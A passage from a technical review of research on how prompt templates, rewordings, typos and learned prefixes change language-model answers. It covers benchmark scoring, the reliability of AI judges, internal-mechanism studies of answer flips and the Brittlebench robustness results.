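| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
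| SimpleQA | not tested | not tested | 0.81 | 88% |

On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, conventional scoring covered only the four open models, so only the first two columns of correlations can be compared fairly. On ARC-Challenge, the average correlation for these models rises from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the average reaches only 0.50, so the order of the open models still depended a good deal on the template.

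The correlation on GPQA is much higher, at 0.90, when all seven models are included, but adding the commercial models could raise it this much without making the ranking of the open ones any more stable. If the three commercial models always took the top three places in the same order, and the open models below them changed places as often as before, the correlation for all seven would be about 0.91. A high correlation across models of very different ability is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark can rank similar ones.

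The multiple-choice results also do not show how much of the improvement is due to the judge. Switching from log-likelihood scoring to the judge changes both the scoring method and what is scored, from the model's probabilities to its written reply. A simple rule that searched the written reply for the chosen option might have done nearly as well, but Hua and colleagues did not test one on these benchmarks.

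A judge could also make scores look stable by being too lenient, since accepting every reply would bring the standard deviation to zero. To rule this out, the researchers had three students mark 3,600 replies from one model per benchmark, covering 50 questions per benchmark in all 12 templates. They compared the students' majority verdicts with the judge's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.92 overall, which makes general leniency an unlikely explanation. It was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, but the students agreed with one another about as poorly there (0.69 on a similar measure).

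Replacing the judge with GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge barely changed the results, with one exception. The standard deviation of Gemini's scores across templates was 2.0 points when Gemini marked its own replies, but 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini marked the same replies. Most of the apparent sensitivity in this case came from the AI judge, so switching to a judge doesn't automatically remove the sensitivity that scoring introduces.

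### Why mathematics shows little difference

MATH is a set of competition problems with definite answers. The conventional scoring method extracts the final answer from a typesetting command that draws a box around it, then simplifies the expression and checks whether it is mathematically equal to the reference. It can accept 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 as the same answer, whereas comparing characters would treat them as different. The average rank correlation was 0.959 with these rules and 0.965 with the judge, and the variation in accuracy was similarly low. Hua and colleagues conclude that fixed rules can be as stable as a judge if they incorporate enough knowledge of the subject.

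The MATH templates probably helped as well. They mostly swap labels, such as "Problem" for "Task" or "Answer" for "Solution", and none requires a different closing phrase. The prompts also contain worked examples that show the model how to present its final answer. The rules therefore had to handle less variety than on the multiple-choice benchmarks.

Once a rule has found a simple numerical answer, checking it is easy. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, compares fixed rules with a GPT-5 judge on questions whose answers are whole numbers. The two agreed on 99.31% of the 70,431 replies in which the rules found an answer. But the rules found one in only 74.1% of all replies, so finding the answer was a much bigger problem than comparing it with the key.

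### Stable scores and changing answers

The students gave the answers from all 12 templates the same mark on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. More than a quarter of the questions, and nearly half of those from GPQA Diamond, were therefore answered correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others. Hua and colleagues nevertheless take these figures as further evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness.

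Scores can be very stable despite these flips. On ARC-Challenge, the students marked replies from Gemma 2, the model whose standard deviation was half a point, and 14% of the questions did not always get the same mark. Suppose that, on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, 860 always get the same mark and the model gets each of the other 140 right with three quarters of the templates, independently of the other questions. The scores will then have a standard deviation of about half a point, but any two templates will disagree on about 52 questions.

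Agreement across all 12 templates is a demanding test because a single exception fails it. Two templates chosen at random disagree less often. The published agreement figures for GPQA imply that such a pair gave different marks on 8% to 16% of the questions. The figure would be 8% if only one of the 12 templates differed from the rest on each question with mixed marks.

MATH had the most stable ranking of models in the study, but GPT-4.1-mini got the same mark with all 12 templates on only 68% of the sampled problems. Some of these flips may be due to the worked examples, which changed from template to template, and others may be due to chance. Hua and colleagues relied on greedy decoding to make the replies repeatable and report no second run of any template, so their figures can't separate the effect of an edit from random variation between runs.

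*FAER* (2026) compares two prompts on 512 questions with numerical answers. With an old extraction rule, the first prompt scored 77.3% and the second 84.6%. With a better rule, which found a number in every reply, they scored 85.7% and 85.0%, so the old rule had created the first prompt's apparent disadvantage. Although the corrected scores were nearly equal, the model gave different numbers under the two prompts on 80 of the 512 questions (15.6%).

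Hua and colleagues' evidence therefore supports the claim that conventional scoring methods greatly exaggerated how much these templates affected accuracy and rankings, but not the stronger claim that the models gave the same answers whatever the template. The first claim may be enough for someone comparing average scores. Answer flips matter more to someone who asks a question once, and later studies of newer models also find flips when average scores stay steady.

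The models in the main experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, and the open ones are small. The result doesn't seem to be limited to recent models. Hua and colleagues repeated the comparison with two older models, and using the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 for Llama 2 7B and from 3.9 to 1.0 for Mistral 7B. They conclude that the older models were also more stable than their scores suggested. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether the same holds for much stronger models.

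The type of edit is a more serious limit. All 12 multiple-choice templates vary the instructions and the form of the answer, but not the question or the order of the options. Log-likelihood scoring is likely to fail under these variations. Results on ARC-Challenge with more than 100 templates of this kind closely matched those with 12. But the study did not include typos, reordered options or irrelevant text, and scoring may account for a smaller share of their effects.

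An earlier experiment suggests that some of the sensitivity comes from first-token scoring. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) edited each MMLU question four times, for example by adding typos, and recorded both the first-token answer and the written one. They measured inconsistency by entropy, which is 0 if all four answers are the same and 0.81 if one differs. With typos, switching from first-token to written answers lowered the average entropy from 0.60 to 0.40 for Gemma 7B and from 0.63 to 0.40 for Llama 2 7B, a reduction of about a third. The remaining inconsistency is equivalent to one answer in four changing on about half of the questions. The switch didn't help with Mistral 7B (0.32 against 0.34), whose first tokens usually matched its written answers.

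### Whether judges depend on their own prompts

An AI judge's verdicts may depend on how its prompt is worded. Hua and colleagues gave the judge the same instructions for all 12 templates within a benchmark, so this does not undermine their comparison between templates. But it matters when comparing scores from two research groups whose judge prompts are worded differently.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) set out to measure this effect in *JudgeSense*, partly in response to Hua and colleagues. They ran 25 judges, nearly all at temperature zero, on a benchmark of 880 items across four tasks. Each judge received every item with two differently worded instructions, while the text being judged stayed the same. For example, one instruction was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only", and another asked whether the statement was accurate.

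The researchers also repeated the prompts unchanged, which gave them a noise floor. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict on all the factual statements when the prompt was repeated and on 95.6% of them when it was reworded. The rewording therefore lowered agreement by 4.4 points. The table shows the average drop across judges.

| Judge's task | Items | Judges included | Agreement lost through rewording |
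|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 250 | 19 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | 250 | 24 | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | 130 | 20 | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 250 | 24 | 3.4 points |

The averages leave out any judge that gave the same verdict on fewer than 90% of a task's items when the prompt was repeated unchanged. Random variation can hide the effect of wording in such a judge. Suppose a judge answers "yes" to a statement 60% of the time with one wording and 40% with another. Two runs agree 52% of the time with the same wording and 48% with different wordings. Measured agreement falls by only 4 points, although the rewording changed the chance of a "yes" by 20 points.

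Much of the large effect on coherence comes from having five points on the scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the five ratings to two, high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most changes on the full scale were by a single point. A rewording that moves some summaries from 3 to 4 and others from 4 to 3 may barely change the average rating.

Judges from the same company may share training data and methods, so the researchers treated each company's judges as one group in their main test. After seeing the first judge's results, they chose 2 points as the smallest loss worth caring about. The losses on coherence and factual statements clearly exceeded 2 points, but the evidence was too weak to establish this for the other two tasks. The study included no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the 40 pairs of instructions ask for the same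 judgment. If some pairs differ slightly in meaning, part of the loss is a reasonable response to a different question.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a more dramatic result from a much smaller test. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of good responses to 29 tasks, 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that task. At temperature 0, with 10 repetitions, the figure fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

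To test wording, Yagubyan took 10 of the tasks and ran each judge 20 times on each task with each of two prompts. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and task. Even if all 20 were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so it was more than a paraphrase. Some majorities would also have changed without any edit. If a judge prefers one response 55% of the time, two sets of 20 runs will have opposite winners about 29% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues' larger study is therefore the better guide to the effect of wording alone.

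In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a Qwen3.5 judge gave the same verdict on 275 of 299 conversations (92.0%) after a change to its prompt. The new version asked for evidence and reasoning before the verdict and specified a different output format. The comparison did not include a rerun of the original prompt, so the changed verdicts in the other 8% could be due to the new prompt, chance or both.

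*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used GPT-4.1 as a judge to compare two models' answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult coding and mathematics requests. Rerunning the default setup at temperature zero moved the overall score by about one point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes, counting each as a win, a loss or a tie. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other. A judge's individual verdicts can therefore change while the average stays nearly the same, as models' answers can.

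Yorke then changed the judge's instructions. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of the outcomes, 6.7 points more than reruns did, but moved the score by only half a point. Asking for the verdict without any reasoning changed 41.6% of the outcomes and lowered the score by 4.1 points, mainly because the judge called many more ties. Both edits change the judge's task, so they show how much a judge's design can matter but not how sensitive the judge is to rewording.

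None of these judges had a reference answer, whereas Hua and colleagues' judge did. Matching a reply to a reference is usually easier than judging it without one. In *VerifyBench* (2025), removing the reference lowered the accuracy of one Qwen3 judge from 94.0% to 78.3%. *Judging the Judges* (2024) gave judges reference answers and tested them with four prompts that varied in length and detail. Agreement with human markers varied relatively little across the prompts for GPT-4 Turbo and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The losses in *JudgeSense* may therefore overstate how much rewording would affect a judge like the one Hua and colleagues used, although their study did not test this.

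A reference answer helps only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and had 13 judge models mark replies against them. With the original references, the judges' accuracy was mostly above 90%. With randomly chosen wrong references on a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected replies that matched the reference but contradicted what it had learned in training. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. An accurate answer key rarely creates this conflict, but where the key contains an error, a judge may mark replies by what it learned in training instead.

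## What happens inside a model when an edit changes its answer

Better scoring removes some apparent flips, and researchers have looked inside models to find out how the remaining ones arise. Because this requires access to a model's internals, the evidence comes from open models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Flips on 677 pairs of problems

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) took school mathematics problems from GSM8K and made a second version of each. The second version changes the characters' names in 341 pairs and the format of numbers in the other 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars" or from "60%" to "60 percent". Three models attempted both versions with greedy decoding. The researchers counted a flip when a model solved the original problem but not the edited one.

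| Model | All pairs | Changed names | Changed number formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

Changing number formats caused about twice as many flips as changing names. But the study does not count answers that went from wrong to right, so the rates don't show how far accuracy fell. It also doesn't report how often answers flip without any edit, a rate that can be high on GSM8K. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran identical prompts with the model's computations in two 16-bit formats. With Qwen2.5-3B, 19 of 100 answers were marked differently, although accuracy differed by only one point.

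Mistral's rates are also surprising given its accuracy in another study. A model can only flip on problems it originally solved, so Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals in the number-format pairs. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured only 39.7% accuracy on GSM8K for a later version of the same model. The studies used different prompts and selections of problems, which may explain the gap, but Han and colleagues' main results do not include accuracy on the originals.

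### Reading the prediction at each layer

These models process text in a series of layers, 32 in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Each layer adds to it the outputs of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and of an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the last token's hidden state into logits for the next token.

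The logit lens applies that matrix early, to the hidden state after an intermediate layer:

p⁽ˡ⁾ = softmax(W h⁽ˡ⁾)

Here h⁽ˡ⁾ is the hidden state after layer l and W is the matrix. The result shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

Han and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the two versions of a problem led to different top tokens. On average, this layer came earlier in pairs that flipped than in pairs that didn't (9.1 versus 11.6 in Mistral, 13.0 versus 14.7 in Llama, and 17.2 versus 19.5 in Qwen). The differences are statistically significant, but the two groups overlap heavily. A random flipped pair diverges earlier than a random unflipped pair only 54% to 61% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

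The researchers also measured the gap between the two sets of probabilities at each layer. In Mistral, the average gap for flipped pairs was about 1.7 times that for stable pairs at layer 4 and 9.9 times at the last layer. Part of the late difference is unavoidable, because flipped pairs by definition end with different predictions.

One index of this growth is the share of steps after the first divergence in which the gap widens. If the versions diverge at layer 12 of 32 and the gap widens in 11 of the 20 remaining steps, the index is 0.55. In Mistral, it averaged 0.616 for flipped pairs and 0.545 for stable ones, with smaller differences in the other models. The index predicted flips slightly better than the first divergence layer did in Mistral and Llama, but not in Qwen.

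All of these findings are correlations. A hard problem might make the internal predictions diverge early and also make the answer more likely to flip, without the early divergence causing the flip. The study also counts a pair as not flipped when the model fails both versions, so the flipped and unflipped groups may differ in difficulty.

### Replacing parts of the computation

Activation patching tests whether an internal state causes a model's answer by copying that state from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". A researcher runs the Colosseum prompt but replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now predicts "Paris", that state was enough to change the answer.

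Han and colleagues studied 60 pairs of problems per model in which the edit had flipped the answer. They ran the edited problem and, one layer at a time, copied in the model's internal states from the original wherever the tokens differed. This restored the right answer in 43 pairs for Llama, 3 for Mistral and none for Qwen. They concluded that Llama's failures pass through a narrow part of the network, while the other two models' failures are more spread out.

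The rates near zero are puzzling because restoring the states of all the changed tokens at a very early layer almost recreates the original problem, which the model had solved. This should often bring back the correct answer if the token positions in the two versions line up. They may not when "$5" becomes "5 dollars", because the number of tokens can change. The low rates could therefore partly reflect how the researchers matched positions.

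*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions that patching results also depend on the prompts and the measure of success, so they show a causal contribution only under one setup. Near-ties are another problem, because small numerical differences between graphics chips could change the answer. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) therefore leaves out answers with a probability margin below 0.10, but Han and colleagues don't describe such a filter.

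A second intervention set the attention or MLP output of a single layer to zero. For Mistral, removing attention restored the right answer in at least one layer in 27 of 60 cases, and removing an MLP did so in 21. For Qwen, the figures were 24 and 29. With so many layers to try, some of these successes could be luck. If each removal had a 2% chance of producing the right answer by chance, 32 independent attempts would succeed at least once for 48% of problems. The evidence for Llama is stronger, because the intervention succeeded at about five layers per problem on average.

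One of the methods Han and colleagues then used to repair the flips added a correction to the hidden states, equal to the average difference between original and edited problems. It fixed 12.2% of Llama's flips, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. They take this as support for their division into localised and more widely spread failures, but the division is based on only three models. They also report no comparison with random corrections of the same size, which would probably turn some fragile answers back too.

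### The margin account

A simpler account, which doesn't require finding the layer where an answer goes wrong, is that an edit slightly shifts the logits of all the possible answers. The answer changes if a rival gains more on the chosen answer than the margin between them. For example, if the same edit to two questions lowers answer A's logit by 0.3 and raises answer B's by 0.4, the model switches from A to B only on a question where A led by less than 0.7.

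| Question | Logit of A | Logit of B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close question, before the edit | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Close question, after the edit | 1.7 | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| Clear question, before the edit | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Clear question, after the edit | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The edit raises B's logit by 0.7 relative to A's on both questions, but the model's answer flips only on the close one, where A's probability falls from 65% to 48%. On the clear question, A's probability falls from 95% to 91%, so A remains the answer. If the edit had raised both logits by the same amount, the probabilities would not have changed.

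Du and colleagues state the condition for any number of answers. Where z is an answer's original logit and Δz its change, the model abandons answer a exactly when some rival b satisfies

Δz(b) − Δz(a) > z(a) − z(b)

This is algebra, so it holds for any model and any edit. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), a study of image classifiers, derives a related limit. A flip is possible only if the margin is no larger than √2 times the length of the vector of logit changes. In the example, the length is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 and the limit is 0.71, so a change of that size can flip the close question but not the clear one.

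Du and colleagues measured the shifts caused by rounding differences between their two number formats. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, wrote different solutions under the two formats to 59 of 100 GSM8K problems. Where the solutions first diverged, the median margin was about 0.00001, and 30 of the 59 cases were exact ties. In comparable steps of solutions that did not diverge, the median margin was about 5.9. The accumulated error in the hidden states was similar in both groups, so the size of the disturbance did not explain which solutions changed.

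An intervention supports the idea that small margins help cause flips. When the researchers recomputed the final conversion to logits in 32-bit arithmetic only where the margin was below 0.001, the share of identical solutions rose from 41% to 63%. But a small margin doesn't guarantee a flip. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's batching experiment, only 4.4% of the 1,405 predictions with a logit gap below 0.05 changed.

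For prompt edits, the evidence is correlational. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) added typos to French questions and removed accents and apostrophes. They scored six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters by log-likelihood on 3,360 questions. In every model, the quarter of originally correct answers with the smallest margins became wrong most often. On a question about dividing 30,000 by 10 and then by 10 again, Qwen3-14B still chose 300 after the researchers removed some accents, though the probability of that answer had changed. It switched to a wrong answer after they removed more.

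Larger models lost less accuracy from these edits, but their probabilities sometimes worsened more. Qwen3-32B lost less accuracy than Qwen3-14B under the heavier edits, yet its average penalty for putting too little probability on the right answer rose more. Wider margins may protect larger models' accuracy even when an edit shifts their probabilities a lot.

Dutta and colleagues used margins to explain why flips in compressed models nearly cancel out, and prompt edits can show the same pattern. In *perturber* (2026), a tool for making meaning-preserving edits, one kind of edit to ARC-Challenge questions left accuracy almost unchanged but changed about fifty answers per model. Later experiments with meaningless text address the separate question of whether a model's uncertainty predicts flips in current models.

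### A formula for how far probabilities shift

The margin account identifies vulnerable answers, but it doesn't explain why an edit that preserves meaning shifts the logits at all. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, analyse the shift with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function near a point by a straight line. If two prompts produce hidden states h₀ and h₁ at some layer, the change in the log-probability of an answer y is approximately

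log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient g gives the rate at which the log-probability changes with each number in the hidden state. The dot product of g and the difference between the hidden states before and after the edit estimates the change in log-probability. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this estimate can't exceed the length of g times the distance between the hidden states.

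Suppose the hidden state has two numbers and g is (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5. An edit that moves the state by (3, −4), a distance of 5, changes the log-probability by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, the maximum for that distance. An edit that moves it the same distance by (4, 3) changes the log-probability by 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The distance therefore determines the maximum change, but the actual change also depends on the direction.

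Liu and Chu tested 11 small models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, the largest with 4 billion parameters. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks into 12 templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states for two templates grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the upper limit still rose. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, which brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models are sensitive because the models spread out prompts with the same meaning instead of grouping them.

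The comparison with the image classifier is weak. Liu and Chu rescaled the classifier's vectors to the same length before measuring distances, but their formula for language models uses the raw distances. Some of the growth could therefore come from longer vectors rather than from prompts moving apart in direction. A distance of 70 may also be too large for the formula, which assumes a straight-line approximation that is reliable only for small changes. If that approximation fails, the upper limit isn't guaranteed.

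Only four of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", while others end with the last option or an instruction. Some of the measured shifts may therefore reflect the first-token problem rather than a change in the answer the model would eventually write. It may also contribute to Liu and Chu's finding that the template usually explained more of the variation in logits than the question did.

Within each model family, models with a higher average limit more often answered correctly under one prompt and incorrectly under another. But this correlation is based on two or three models per family. Their intervention gives more direct evidence. They ran one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from the other prompt, and let the remaining layers run. On ARC-Challenge with Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log-probability was 2.49 without the replacement, a factor of about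 12 in probability. It fell to 1.66 with the replacement a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 halfway and 0.73 at three quarters.

This shows that the hidden state carries part of the effect. Some reduction is unsurprising, since a later replacement leaves fewer layers in which the runs can differ. The replacement removes differences in both distance and direction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of one from the other. A change in log-probability also doesn't imply a flip, since a right answer that falls from 90% to 60% is still the most likely one.

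### How typos affect tokens and attention

In most of Liu and Chu's comparisons, typos moved the hidden state further than formatting changes did, and paraphrases moved it least. Tokenization is a likely reason. A tokenizer may represent "melted" as one token but split "meltde" into several unusual fragments.

Zhu and colleagues studied this in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They replaced letters with those on neighbouring keys, swapped adjacent letters or inserted fillers such as "um", at rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of words. The typos lowered accuracy, but the fillers hardly lowered it.

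The researchers measured attention to see what changed inside the models. When a layer's attention mechanism brings information to a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. When 30% of words had swapped letters, the damaged tokens received from 17% of the total weight in Llama-3.1-8B to 53% in Qwen3.5-9B. Fillers received less than 2.5% at every severity level. The shift in attention towards damaged tokens was strongest in Llama's middle and final layers and in Qwen's later layers. Attention to damaged tokens increased with severity partly because there were more of them, but their share of attention often exceeded their share of the prompt.

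Typos also add tokens to the prompt, so Zhu and colleagues compared them with padding that added the same number. On 500 GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.4% without edits, 66.2% with padding, 64.2% with neighbouring-key typos and 68.2% with swapped letters. These results don't clearly separate the effect of fragmentation from that of length, because the 2-point difference between padding and neighbouring-key typos is small for 500 problems, and swapped letters lowered the score less than padding did.

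A larger analysis of 4,160 examples found that more fragmentation was correlated with more right-to-wrong flips, even after accounting for length. Fragmentation alone isn't enough to cause a flip, however. In a test of Llama-3.3-70B on 100 GSM8K problems, simulated scanning errors broke up more words than swapped letters did, but the model scored 91% with scanning errors and 79% with swapped letters, compared with 95% without edits. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the fragments from scanning errors are more familiar to the model.

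Their main intervention tested whether the redirected attention causes the errors. While a model processed a GSM8K problem with typos, they replaced its attention, the content of its tokens, or both with those from a run without typos. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each replacement recovered. A negative figure means accuracy fell further.

| Restored | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
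|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Token content only | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

Each figure comes from only 100 problems and is imprecise, especially for Qwen, which had lost only 14 points. Restoring both comes close to giving the model the original problem, so the gains in the last row are not surprising. Restoring attention alone is more informative because it lowered accuracy further, significantly in three of the four models. Suppressing attention to unusual tokens also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, by up to 31 points. The redirected attention therefore seems to help the models read damaged words, even though it accompanies the errors.

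When swapped characters altered a number in a GSM8K problem, 77% of previously right answers became wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. But these edits don't preserve meaning. Swapping the digits in 48 gives 84, and the answer counted as wrong may be right for the new number. In the same analysis, the amount of redirected attention did not independently predict flips.

In a more controlled test, Zhu and colleagues placed typos either in text needed for the solution or in an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points in the first case and 2.5 in the second. This is causal evidence that location matters, though the relevant text may also have contained numbers. They examined only the replies of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so the findings about attention apply only to the open models.

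### Learned prefixes and syllogisms

Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, measured margins directly while trying to push them in a chosen direction. The questions were syllogisms, such as "All R are Q, all Q are P, therefore all R are P". A program computed whether each argument was valid and whether its statements could all be true together. Chen then placed a soft prefix before the prompt. A soft prefix is a short series of vectors that take the place of tokens but need not correspond to any text. Chen trained the prefix to turn correct answers into wrong ones and left the model unchanged.

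The main experiments tried to turn "valid" into "invalid" and "cannot all be true" into "can all be true". Extra premises can't justify either change, so a flip isn't a sensible response to new information. The margin is defined here from the wrong answer's side:

M = score of the wrong target answer − score of the correct answer

M is negative when the model is right, and the answer flips when the prefix makes it positive.

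Chen tested flips in both directions on two larger models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 31B, using four splits of the syllogisms into training and test sets. The learned prefixes beat random prefixes of the same size in all 16 comparisons, by 37 to 99 percentage points. With new wordings or rephrased prompts, learned prefixes turned 54% to 56% of Gemma's correct "valid" judgments into "invalid", while random ones turned fewer than 1%. Because the random prefixes had the same size, the size of a disturbance alone can't explain the flips, and its direction must also matter, as in the Taylor formula.

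Much of the learned prefixes' effect was a general push toward one answer. Adding 2 to the target answer's score on every question, without any prefix, flipped 75% to 78% of the targeted answers from Qwen3.6, so those answers must have been correct by margins of less than 2. The effect depended on the target. In the opposite directions, learned prefixes flipped only 25% to 40% of Qwen3.6's answers and 8% to 18% of Gemma's, though this was still more than random prefixes flipped.

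Chen also tried to use an answer's margin without a prefix to predict its margin with one. For Qwen3.6 and the smaller Qwen3-8B, simple formulas often predicted which targeted answers would flip, but generally not how far their margins would move. The formulas predicted Gemma's margins better overall. So a prefix only roughly shifts all margins by the same amount, even where the starting margin helps identify vulnerable answers.

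In a patching experiment, restoring the states of all the prompt's tokens late in the network removed 74% to 82% of the change in margin. Restoring only the states of the syllogism's tokens removed almost none of it. The effect therefore depended on the wider prompt, including the question and the instructions for answering, more than on the model's representation of the logical statements.

These interventions are causal, but each test set contained only six logical forms that the prefixes were meant to flip. Learned vectors also differ from edits a user could type. For comparison, Chen placed neutral phrases before the prompts, and these changed a few answers during development but none in the test set.

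## Typos, spacing and paraphrases on frontier models

The evidence on how flips arise inside models comes mostly from small open models, and larger ones might be less sensitive to misspelt or reworded questions. To investigate this, Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built Brittlebench, a program that edits the questions in existing benchmarks and compares a model's scores before and after. They tested two commercial models from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and six open ones: Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to save computation.

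### Fifteen edits and a check on their meaning

Six of Brittlebench's 15 edits are word-level. They add typos, delete common words such as "of", merge words, split words, put spaces around punctuation, or insert runs of extra spaces. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, a far higher rate than most people's.

Three padding edits put five quotation marks, five spaces or five line breaks at both ends of the prompt. Three augmentation edits add text, such as a persona for the model or an emotional appeal. For the last three edits, GPT-4o paraphrased each question by changing its words, changing its sentence structure, or rewriting it freely.

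The main results cover six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (mathematical word problems) and LogiQA (logical reasoning about short texts). A smaller test used HumanEval (programming problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

The researchers counted an edit as meaning-preserving if the question still had the same correct answer and contained everything needed to find it. GPT-5, using more reasoning than in the main test, compared 2,400 edited multiple-choice questions with the originals. The sample covered the four edits most likely to destroy meaning: typos, deleted words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 found only five failures, caused by damage to phrases such as "greater than". Three human annotators judged a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time. But the annotators and GPT-5 saw both versions of each question,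 and a garbled word is much easier to read with the original beside it.

### What the edits cost

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the models lost to each kind of edit on the multiple-choice benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt. The first number in each cell is the loss from the most harmful edit of that kind, which Romanou and colleagues report in their main results. The number in brackets is the average loss over all edits of that kind, calculated from their detailed results.

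| Kind of edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level (6 edits) | 6.5 (3.2) | 9.3 (5.5) | 7.5 (2.5) | 7.5 (3.8) |
| Padding (3 edits) | 1.9 (−0.2) | 0.8 (0.0) | 5.4 (4.0) | 6.7 (3.2) |
| Augmentation (3 edits) | 1.6 (1.0) | 4.8 (4.3) | 0.8 (0.5) | 1.9 (1.4) |
| Paraphrase (3 edits) | 0.4 (0.1) | 5.7 (5.0) | 0.5 (0.4) | 0.9 (0.8) |

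Word-level edits hurt all four models. Claude lost 4.3 points to typos and 6.5 to extra spaces, but only 0.2 to spaces around punctuation. Typos probably disturb models partly because they break up tokens. Paraphrases hardly affected any model except GPT-5.

Reporting only the worst edit in each group makes the losses look larger. Claude's 1.9-point loss for padding comes from quotation marks alone. Spaces and line breaks raised its score by 1.5 and 1.0 points, so padding helped slightly on average. Choosing the worst result also favors edits whose measured loss is too high by chance. Suppose every edit truly lowers the score by 3 points and each measurement has a standard error of 1 point. The worst of three measured losses will then average about 3.8 points, and the worst of six about 4.3. The word-level group contains twice as many edits as the others, so its reported loss will tend to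 be slightly larger even if its edits are no more harmful.

The study's headline figure, a loss of about 21%, comes from a single edit on the smallest Llama model. Putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 43.5% to 21.9%. Scoring may explain part of this loss. The prompt told the open models to put their final letter inside a tag, and the quotation marks may have led the model to omit the tag, so the extraction program could not find an answer. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the same edit lowered the score to 10.7%. Guessing on questions with four or five options would give 20% to 25%, so many of the replies probably had no answer that the program could read.

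GPT-5's results are also hard to interpret. It scored 74.0% on the unedited questions, less than Qwen3-4B (75.7%), so these figures are a poor guide to how GPT-5 performs with its normal reasoning. All 12 edits other than padding lowered its score by at least 3.5 points, including the one that only puts spaces around punctuation. The losses differed greatly between benchmarks, and the 95% confidence interval for the loss from the worst paraphrase runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

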